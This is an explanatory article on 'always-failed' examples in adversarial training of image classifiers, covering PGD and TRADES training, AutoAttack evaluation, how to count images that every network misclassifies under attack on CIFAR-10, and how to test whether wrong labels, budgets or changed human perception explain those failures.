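# Always-failed examples in adversarial training: how to count them, what they do to learning, and how to treat them

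## Adversarial training and the examples it never gets right

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to provoke a mistake, and the network learns from the altered image under its original label. This is among the most effective defences known, but on the most common benchmark, a small network trained this way still misclassifies about half of the altered test images. It misclassifies largely the same images whichever variant of the method its developers choose. Some researchers call these images always-failed.

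### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, which appears in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by solving a minimisation problem, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". These changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can do well on ordinary noisy images and still be easy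 to attack.

Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make. Most work on always-failed examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, usually with a budget of 8/255. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower any or all of these 3,072 values by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

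### What adversarial training minimises

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs drawn from the data distribution. The network's parameters are $\theta$, $\delta$ is a perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The loss $L$ grows as the network puts less probability on the right class. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, finding the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation, choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as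 possible.

If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network. But training minimises the average of these losses, which can fall a long way while some images keep a high loss. The label $y$ also stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. Both the averaging and the fixed label matter for the images the network never gets right.

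### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, its sign shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
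3. Move every value by one fixed step, typically 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value (the projection).
5. Repeat from the second step. PGD-10 takes ten steps, PGD-100 a hundred.

As a formula, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

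Suppose a pixel's red value is 100, so the attacker may use anything from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Crossing the full range takes eight steps of 2, so ten steps are enough from any starting point.

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum, but not proof. As Brau and colleagues point out, training with an approximate attack minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

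Because PGD is only an approximation, its successes are stronger evidence than its failures. When PGD produces an image that the network misclassifies, anyone can confirm the error by running the image through the network. When it produces no such image, a stronger attack may still succeed. The number of images on which a network fails under PGD is therefore a lower bound on the number that can be attacked successfully.

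### Two ways to train

PGD-AT is the standard version and follows the formula closely. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels. The loss does not include the unperturbed images.

TRADES, a widely used alternative, minimises the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's output probabilities for that image and for its perturbed version. The trainer chooses the penalty's weight. The penalty does not use the label, so when the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, the penalty still pulls its output for the perturbed version towards the same wrong answer.

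### How researchers measure the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Under Brau and colleagues' strict definition, robust accuracy is the probability that the network classifies an input correctly and that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so papers report the share of images still classified correctly under a named attack, which overstates robust accuracy if the attack is weak.

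The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refinements of PGD with different loss functions, and a third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients, which helps against defences that only make gradients uninformative. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its diversity, automatic convergence checks and fixed settings, which leave an evaluator nothing to tune.

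*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports typical results for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three runs, PGD-AT gave 82.92% clean accuracy, 51.81% under PGD-10 and 46.74% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.02% clean accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. Switching to AutoAttack uncovered more failures than running PGD for longer. Ninety more PGD steps lowered robust accuracy only to 50.34%, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.6 points.

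Of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the PGD-AT network misclassifies about 1,700 with no attack, about 4,800 under PGD-10 and about 5,300 under AutoAttack. Assuming that an attack which raises the loss seldom corrects a mistake by accident, roughly a third of the failures under either attack are images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. An explanation of why perturbed images are misclassified has to cover these as well as the images that the network gets wrong only after perturbation.

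Larger networks trained on more data do much better. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet, trained with 300 million synthetic images. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust model, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, according to RobustBench.

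| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | – | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% | Wang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16, TRADES and synthetic images | 93.68% | – | 73.71% | RobustBench |

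The ResNet-18 figures are still ordinary for a network of that size. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a recent method that needs little compute. Even the top model on the leaderboard fails on about 26% of the test images. Some of these images may be impossible for any model to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, they then showed perturbed images to people, who also got about one in ten wrong because the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that estimate holds, about ten of the 26 percentage points come from images that no longer match their labels.

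### What "always" means

An example is always-failed if every model in a comparison misclassifies its perturbed version. Which examples qualify depends on the models compared, and there are at least three ways to choose them.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "always-failed examples" in October 2024, trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different method: PGD-AT, TRADES, MART (which adds an extra penalty for images that the network misclassifies) and Consistency-AT (which rewards similar outputs on perturbed versions of differently cropped or flipped copies of an image). They attacked each network with PGD-10 on the test images and reported that all four failed on up to 40% of them. They computed the perturbations separately against each network, so the four networks failed on the same original images but may have seen different altered versions.

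One can also follow a single network through training and look for training images whose perturbed versions it misclassifies after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. This method compares successive states of one network on images it has had many chances to learn.

Research on memorisation suggests yet another comparison, between models whose training data lacked the example. *DeMem* (2024) sets out the usual memorisation score for an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

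$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained model. For adversarial training the natural adaptation is to put the perturbed image in place of $x_i$. An example always fails when left out if the second probability is close to zero. The score alone does not settle this: it is near 0 both for an image that models get right either way and for one that they get wrong either way. Only the second probability separates the two.

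These choices can pick out different images. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied atypical images, which have few close relatives in the training set. By the end of adversarial training, a ResNet-18 classified about 80% of the atypical training images correctly under attack, and a larger WideResNet classified almost all of them correctly. Yet robustness on the atypical test images hardly improved. The paper's explanation is that an atypical image belongs to a tiny group with perhaps one or two training examples, too few to learn robustness from. So for the WideResNet, almost no atypical training image failed at every epoch, although many would presumably have failed if they had been left out of training.

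*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that PGD-AT could fail to converge on training images with completely random labels, even though the networks had enough capacity to memorise them. Failure throughout one PGD-AT run is therefore weak evidence that other methods would fail on the same images. The length of the run also matters, because networks continue to fit hard-to-fit training images late in training, often leading to robust overfitting (a fall in robust accuracy on test images).

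The test-set count by Wang and colleagues, which covers images that all four of their networks get wrong, is closest to the left-out comparison because none of the networks trained on those images. The count cannot show whether a network would have learned such an image by training on it. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) uses a looser definition, calling an image a failure case when one trained network misclassifies its perturbed version. A second run of the same method might get that image right.

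## How to count always-failed examples

A count of always-failed examples comes from a table with one row per image and one column per model. The columns can be networks trained with different methods, repeated runs of one method, or the successive epochs of a single run. The procedure is the same in each case:

1. Fix the attack, its settings and the perturbation budget, and keep them the same for every column.
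2. Attack each image against each model. Enter 1 if the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it does not.
3. Add up each row.
4. Count the rows that add up to zero.

If $c_{ij}$ is the entry for image $i$ and model $j$, and there are $m$ models, image $i$ is always-failed when $\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij} = 0$. Here is a made-up example with four networks, each trained with a different method:

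| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each network fails on three of the five images (60%), and two images (40%) are always-failed across all four networks. The row totals also give the share of images on which all the networks agree, three out of five. A fifth network that got image 4 right would cut the always-failed count to one. Adding a network can lower this count but never raise it, so a count over four networks is not comparable with a count over twenty.

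### What distorts the count

A weak attack misses failures. Missing them on just one network can make the count of always-failed examples too low, since the share of images that every network gets wrong cannot exceed the lowest failure rate of any single network. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested four methods on CIFAR-10, including GAIRAT, which gives extra weight to images near the decision boundary. The GAIRAT network had 59.51% accuracy under PGD-10 and 59.33% under PGD with 1,000 steps, but only 32.34% under AutoAttack. The PGD-AT, TRADES and MART networks lost just 4 to 7 points when the attack changed from PGD-10 to AutoAttack. From these figures, the four networks could all fail on at most 40.5% of images under PGD-10 and 51.4% under AutoAttack, and running PGD for longer would hardly have changed the first limit.

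The budget has an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy at several budgets for their four ResNet-18 networks, all trained at 8/255. They do not report the share of images that all four networks fail on at each budget, but the four failure rates limit its range. The share is at most the lowest of the four rates. It is at least the sum of the four rates minus 300%, or zero if that is negative, because an image that is not always-failed can account for at most three failures.

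| Budget | Lowest possible joint failure | Highest possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0% | 16.6% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 27.4% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 34.5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 16/255 | 31.4% | 79.4% |
| 32/255 | 97.0% | 98.8% |

At a budget of 32/255, at least 97% of the test images are always-failed across the four methods, so the label no longer distinguishes unusual images from the rest.

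The count also depends on which checkpoint (saved state of the network) the researcher tests. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and cut the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Under ten-step PGD, the error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Using the final checkpoint instead of the best one therefore adds about eight percentage points of failures on test images. It reduces failures on training images, because the error there keeps falling. Wang and colleagues report results from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, which is the one with the lowest failure rate under that attack.

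Data augmentation causes a different problem, mainly for counts on training images. Developers usually show the network a randomly altered copy of each image in every epoch. Wang and colleagues, for example, add a four-pixel border, crop the image at random and mirror it half the time. If a researcher records successes during training, each epoch's entry for an image comes from a slightly different picture, and a single favourable crop in a hundred epochs takes the image off the always-failed list. The parameters also change between the first and last batch of an epoch, so the entries for one epoch come from slightly different networks. Researchers can avoid both problems by running a separate pass over the original images after each epoch, with the parameters held fixed. This requires one more attack per image per epoch.

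### Four methods, largely the same failures

Wang and colleagues compared four methods and sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by how many of the four networks PGD-10 fooled. For more than 80% of the images, it fooled either none of the networks or all four. The always-failed images, which are those where it fooled all four, made up as much as 40% of the test set, or about 4,000 images. The networks also showed similar patterns of confusion between classes.

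The two figures are consistent. Wang and colleagues' PGD-10 accuracies imply failure rates of 48.2% for PGD-AT, 47.9% for TRADES, 46.4% for MART and 46.8% for Consistency-AT, or about 1.89 failures per image. If the networks disagree on fewer than 20% of the images, those images account for at most 0.6 of the 1.89, since at most three networks fail on each. At least 1.29 must come from images on which all four fail, so these make up at least 32% of the test set. Their share also can't exceed 46.4%, the lowest of the four failure rates. This range of about 32% to 46.4% doesn't depend on the reported 40%.

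That count used separate perturbations for each network, so Wang and colleagues also ran a transfer experiment in which every network saw the same altered images. They generated PGD-10 examples against one network, split them into those that fooled it and those that did not, and tested both groups on the other three networks. Most examples in each group had the same result on the other networks as on the first. The findings were similar whichever of the four networks they used to generate the examples.

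Part of this result would appear even if the perturbations did not transfer. The four networks misclassify between 16.6% and 22.1% of the test images without any attack, and nearly all of those images are in the group that fooled the first network. When the other networks misclassify the same unperturbed images, they will usually misclassify the perturbed versions too. A cleaner test would use only images that all four networks classify correctly before the attack.

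Examples made for another network are also weaker. Dong and colleagues attacked their PGD-AT network with examples computed against a WideResNet using 1,000-step PGD. The PGD-AT network's accuracy was 62.24%, compared with 51.04% when the same attack targeted it directly. Counting failures on one shared set of altered images will therefore usually give a lower count than attacking each network separately.

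### How much overlap chance would produce

Four networks that each fail on nearly half the images will share some failures by luck. If the failures were independent, the share of images on which all four fail would be the product of the four rates:

$$0.482 \times 0.479 \times 0.464 \times 0.468 \approx 0.050$$

If the four networks failed independently, they would all fail on about 5% of the images, or 500, compared with the reported 4,000. They would all succeed on 7.7%, so they would agree on about 13% of the images, whereas the real networks agree on more than 80%. The four networks cannot all fail on more than 46.4% of the images, because that is the MART network's own failure rate. The reported joint failure of 40% means that about 86% of the images that fool the MART network also fool the other three.

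Failure therefore depends heavily on the image. Neither chance nor a weakness specific to one method can explain the overlap. The networks share easy images as well as hard ones. Suppose that 40% of the images always failed and that each network failed at random on about 12% of the rest, the rate needed to match the networks' average accuracy. They would then agree on about 76% of the images, less than the reported 80%.

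Wang and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training should not require a perturbed image to keep its original class, and they propose extra classes for such images. The overlap alone does not support this conclusion, because all four networks had the same architecture, the same 50,000 training images and the same budget. Mislabelled photographs, too few similar training images or too small a network could each make all four fail on the same images, whatever the objective.

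Shared difficulty also occurs outside adversarial training. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks trained without attacks learn images in a similar order, even when their starting parameters and architectures differ.

Larger networks give more direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues repeated the four methods with a WideResNet-28-10, the PGD-10 failure rates fell to between 41.5% and 44.3%, although the training objectives had not changed. The top model on RobustBench fails on only 26.3% of the test images under AutoAttack, and its developers trained it with TRADES, one of the methods whose objective Wang and colleagues call too strict. Adding that model to the comparison would reduce the always-failed share to about 26.3% at most and remove at least a third of the 4,000 images. Many of these images can therefore be classified correctly under attack without changing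 the labels. This does not show that the objective is harmless, because the model is much larger and had far more training data.

A useful control would train four PGD-AT networks that differ only in their random starting parameters and count the images on which all four fail. If that count were also near 40%, the choice of method would have little effect on which images fail. If it were closer to 46%, whether some images fail would depend on the method.

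### Larger sets of classes

The comparison with chance matters more on datasets where accuracy is lower. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes taken from the much larger ImageNet collection. Wang and colleagues report PGD-10 accuracy for the same four methods on both, though not how many images fool all four networks. The accuracies give these limits for ResNet-18 at 8/255:

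| Dataset | Lowest possible joint failure | If failures were independent | Highest possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 5.0% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 24.2% | 69.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11.1% | 36.6% | 77.0% |

A joint failure rate of 40% would be barely above chance on Tiny-ImageNet, but it is eight times the chance rate on CIFAR-10. To compare datasets, one can divide the gap between the observed count and chance by the gap between the upper limit and chance. On CIFAR-10 this gives (40 − 5.0) / (46.4 − 5.0), or about 85%.

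On full ImageNet, Rice and colleagues report that one network's error under PGD with a budget of 4/255 was 62.7% at the best checkpoint and averaged 85.5% over the last five epochs. A joint count that includes this network can therefore be at most 62.7% or 85.5%, depending only on when the researcher stops training. The same choice moves this limit by 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

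### Counting on training images

For training images, the columns are usually the epochs of a single run. The count falls sharply after the first cut in the learning rate, when the network starts to memorise images it had been getting wrong.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, plotted robust accuracy (accuracy on perturbed images) by epoch for different groups of CIFAR-10 training images. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy started to rise on the 10,000 hardest images but stayed the same on the 10,000 easiest. Most of the images that leave the always-failed list after the cut will therefore be among the harder ones.

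Another of their experiments shows how far the count can fall. They trained one network on all 50,000 images and another on the 45,000 left after removing the 5,000 hardest. By the end of training, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, so almost none of them counted as failures. The second network failed on practically all of them, with 0% robust accuracy.

A count over epochs should therefore state which epochs it covers. Suppose a 160-epoch run cuts the learning rate at epoch 80, and the network gets an image wrong until epoch 95 and right from then on. The image is always-failed over the first 80 epochs but not over the whole run, and a run that stopped at epoch 90 would also have counted it as always-failed. Counting up to the cut finds the images that the network cannot fit at a high learning rate, while counting over the whole run finds only those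 it cannot even memorise. Dong and colleagues note that a network eventually fits every training image if it trains for enough epochs.

### Graded measures of difficulty

The number of always-failed examples depends so much on the length of training that researchers often score each training image instead of sorting images into two groups. Three of these scores use the record of a whole training run.

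Lee and colleagues used *accumulated 0-1 loss* to find their hardest images. This measure counts the epochs in which the network gets an image wrong, so an image that failed in every one of $T$ epochs has a score of $T$.

*Learning stability*, which Dong and colleagues introduced for adversarial training, is the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\{\,t : f(t, x+\delta) = y(x),\; t = 1,\dots,T\,\}\Big|$$

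In this formula, $f(t,\cdot)$ is the network at epoch $t$, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $y(x)$ is the true label. With the same attack and the same epochs, learning stability is 1 minus the accumulated 0-1 loss divided by $T$, so both measures rank the images by difficulty in the same order. An image that fails at every epoch has a stability of 0, and an image that the network gets right in 40 of 160 epochs has a stability of 0.25.

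Dong and colleagues found that the value varies a lot with the number of epochs, but that the ranking of images is consistent across random starting parameters, training lengths, three training methods (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) and three architectures. For a steadier ranking, they trained a ResNet-18 ten times for 160 epochs each and averaged each image's rank over the runs. This gave only about 1,600 distinct values for 50,000 images, so many images tied. The averaged ranking is fine enough to divide the training set into ten groups by difficulty but too coarse to order individual images.

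*Average adversarial loss* also reflects how badly the network fails. Suppose a network assigns one perturbed image a 45% probability of its true class and a 50% probability of another class, and assigns a second perturbed image only a 1% probability of its true class. It misclassifies both, but the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability) is 0.80 for the first and 4.61 for the second. If this happened at every epoch, both images would have a learning stability of 0, but their average losses would differ.

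Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, turned this loss into a rank. They average the loss on the perturbed image over all epochs, written $\overline{\mathcal{L}}(x)$, and compare it with that of an image $\tilde{x}$ drawn at random from the same set:

$$d(x) = \Pr\big[\overline{\mathcal{L}}(x) < \overline{\mathcal{L}}(\tilde{x})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\overline{\mathcal{L}}(x) = \overline{\mathcal{L}}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

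The score is close to 0 for the hardest image and close to 1 for the easiest. For example, if five images have average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3, the image at 1.6 scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The 0.2 is for the one image in five with a higher loss, and the 0.1 is for the image itself, which counts half because its loss is equal. Because the score is relative, some image is always the hardest, even if the network classifies every image correctly. A score near 0 therefore does not prove that an image is always-failed.

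In practice, the loss and the error give similar rankings. Liu and colleagues also ranked examples by average 0-1 error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.947 for a ResNet-18 and 0.955 for a WideResNet-34. They chose the loss because it makes finer distinctions.

Liu and colleagues also argue that an image's rank hardly depends on the architecture or the length of training. To test this, they measured the average difference in images' scores between two settings. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about one third on average (they give 0.375). The difference was 0.023 between a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and one trained for 200, and 0.030 between the 200-epoch ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34.

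Liu and colleagues describe these numbers as results under PGD, but they may come from unperturbed images. The average difference between repeated runs of the 100-epoch ResNet-18 is 0.0189 in this comparison, exactly the figure they give elsewhere for unperturbed images, whereas their figure for repeated runs under PGD is 0.0857. If the comparison does describe difficulty without an attack, it does not show that difficulty under attack is equally stable. A difference of 0.0857 means that an image moves on average by about 4,300 places out of 50,000 from one run to the next, which is small enough to separate very hard images from easy ones but too large to fix an exact cut-off. The comparisons by Dong and colleagues are better evidence on architecture because they come from adversarially trained networks.

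Whichever score researchers use, they have to compute it under the attack they are studying. Liu and colleagues found an average difference of 0.171 between the ranking under PGD and the ranking on unperturbed images, about half of what unrelated rankings would give. Many images that are hard under attack are therefore not especially hard without one. On test images, the difference between the PGD ranking and rankings under ordinary image damage ranged from 0.187 for brightness changes to 0.308 for contrast changes, and the contrast figure is close to what unrelated rankings would give.

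Dong and colleagues tried three other scores: the probability the network assigns to the true class of the unperturbed image, the first epoch in which it classifies the perturbed image correctly, and the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. All three were related to learning stability, but they ranked examples less consistently across training settings.

Two of them also handle always-failed images badly. An image that fails at every epoch has no first correct epoch. If a network confidently misclassifies an image before any attack, changing the prediction may take a large perturbation. The image can then look robust even though the network has never classified it correctly.

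## How to find out why an example fails

Every network tested may fail on an image because its label is wrong, or because the networks are too small to classify it, even if the photograph is clear. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the training objective, but several more ordinary causes could produce them, and each can be checked in a different way.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

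The simplest check is to look at the image. Liu and colleagues displayed some of the easiest and hardest images of each class in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The easiest images looked much alike, while the hardest were far more varied and included some that were ambiguous or mislabeled. These examples don't show how common such problems are among the hardest images.

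Existing human labels can replace much of the work of inspecting CIFAR-10's training images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes CIFAR-10N, which adds three labels per training image from a pool of 747 online workers. If all three workers chose the same class and it differs from the official label, the official label is probably wrong. If they chose different classes, the image is probably ambiguous. However, workers can make the same mistake. The same paper reports groups of similar images, especially of deer and cats, whose wrong human labels a network could learn without memorising each one. CIFAR-10N covers only training images, so anyone checking the always-failed test images has to collect new labels.

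### Errors without any perturbation

Networks misclassify some images even without an attack. To find them, a researcher runs the unperturbed images through every network in the comparison. Some papers leave such images out. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, computes attack success only over images that the model classified correctly beforehand. This can lower the reported failure rate considerably, since the PGD-AT ResNet-18 from Wang and colleagues fails under PGD-10 on 48.2% of all test images but on only about 37.5% of those it classified correctly before the attack.

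Errors on unperturbed images can explain only part of the overlap between the four methods. The most accurate of the four networks misclassifies 16.6% of the 10,000 unperturbed test images, so all four can be wrong on at most 1,660 images before the attack. If 4,000 images are always-failed, that network classifies at least 2,340 of them correctly before the attack.

An extra column for the predictions of an ordinary network, trained without attacks, is also useful. The PGD-AT network misclassifies about 1,710 unperturbed test images and an ordinary ResNet-18 only about 700, so the ordinary network must be right on at least 1,010 of those 1,710. Those errors come from adversarial training, not from the images. Across RobustBench, Bunzel found that clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture on CIFAR-10, and 17.5 points below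 on CIFAR-100. If the ordinary network also misclassifies an image, the image or its label is more likely to be at fault.

### A budget too large for the image

A researcher can test whether the perturbation budget explains the failure by shrinking it in steps and noting where the network starts to classify the attacked image correctly. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so a perfect attack would give each image a single threshold for each network. If the network fails on an image at 4/255 but classifies it correctly at 6/255, the attack is unreliable.

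The threshold alone does not show that the budget is unreasonable, because any image that the network classifies correctly without perturbation will survive a small enough attack. A fair comparison needs a threshold for people as well. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class:

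$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a perturbation, $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people would give, $y$ is the original label, and $\bot$ means that people cannot label the image. If $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is 5/255, a budget of 8/255 is too large for that image, and no network should keep the original label for every perturbation within the budget. If $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is 20/255 and a perturbation of size 3/255 changes the network's prediction, the failure is due to the network.

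Comparing pixel values is enough to identify one cause of failure, without asking people or running a network. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 16/255 in every pixel value, a third image lies within 8/255 of both. No network can give that third image both labels, so at least one of the original two must fail.

Retraining at a smaller budget is a different test from shrinking the attack on a finished network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack failure rates for WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with a fast method, each attacked at its training budget. The rates were 23.9% at 2/255, 37.9% at 4/255 and 57.6% at 8/255. Errors on unperturbed images also rose, from 11.0% to 14.3% to 20.2%. An error on an unperturbed image can therefore also come from too large a training budget, which retraining at 2/255 would reveal.

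### Perturbations that change what people see

Keeping an image's label fixed is correct only if no perturbation within the budget changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group classified the attacked version of every image and then the clean version, choosing one of the ten classes and stating low or high confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

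People were right on about 64% of the attacked images and GPT-4 on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues report a human accuracy of 90.46% for the whole test set, which assumes that people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. They counted an attacked image as still fitting its label if two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the test set. On 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

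The ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted comes from a formula for the loss which, for perfect synthetic training images, reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. With unlimited parameters and images only $E$ remains, which they put at 0.48. Their conversion from loss to accuracy turns this into 89.8%. A second formula that they fitted gives an $E$ of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%, so the ceiling is uncertain by a few points. Its closeness to the human accuracy is suggestive, but two similar percentages do not show that the same images lie behind both.

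People also misread some of the clean versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images. If that means percentage points, they got about 300 clean images and about 950 attacked ones wrong, so the perturbation would account for about 650 errors, or 6.6% of the test set. Both that figure and the 7.3% above are lower than the ten points implied by a 90% ceiling. All these numbers are imprecise because only three people were tested, all from the team that built the network.

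Other experiments confirm the effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second each. At the largest budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect. Spread evenly over the image, that budget would change every pixel value by about 20/255. The contrast between the networks suggests that attacks on robust networks more often change what people see. The count of 727 comes from a very robust network, so it may overstate the problem for a ResNet-18. Even if all 727 images were on the always-failed list for the four ResNet-18 networks, they would make up only 18% of the 4,000 images on it.

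The evidence at 8/255 is weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that mostly agreed with the network on two attacked images, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This proves little, because there were only two images, both selected, and a short list of possible answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on the same kind of network within 8/255. Some of the perturbations were interpretable, such as a cat taking on features of a dog, but others were not.

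In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader idea that robust networks come to classify as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, whereas a person's choice matched the majority choice of other people at least 85% of the time. Among 17 further robust classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often.

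In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, most of the resulting pictures looked like noise to people, and only a few classes had recognisable animals.

Neither experiment was limited to small perturbations of real photographs, so neither refutes the count of 727. But they show that another robust network is a poor substitute for asking people. People can also still recognize an image when the perturbation is plainly visible. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified more than 93% of photographs correctly under obvious geometric masks that badly misled several models.

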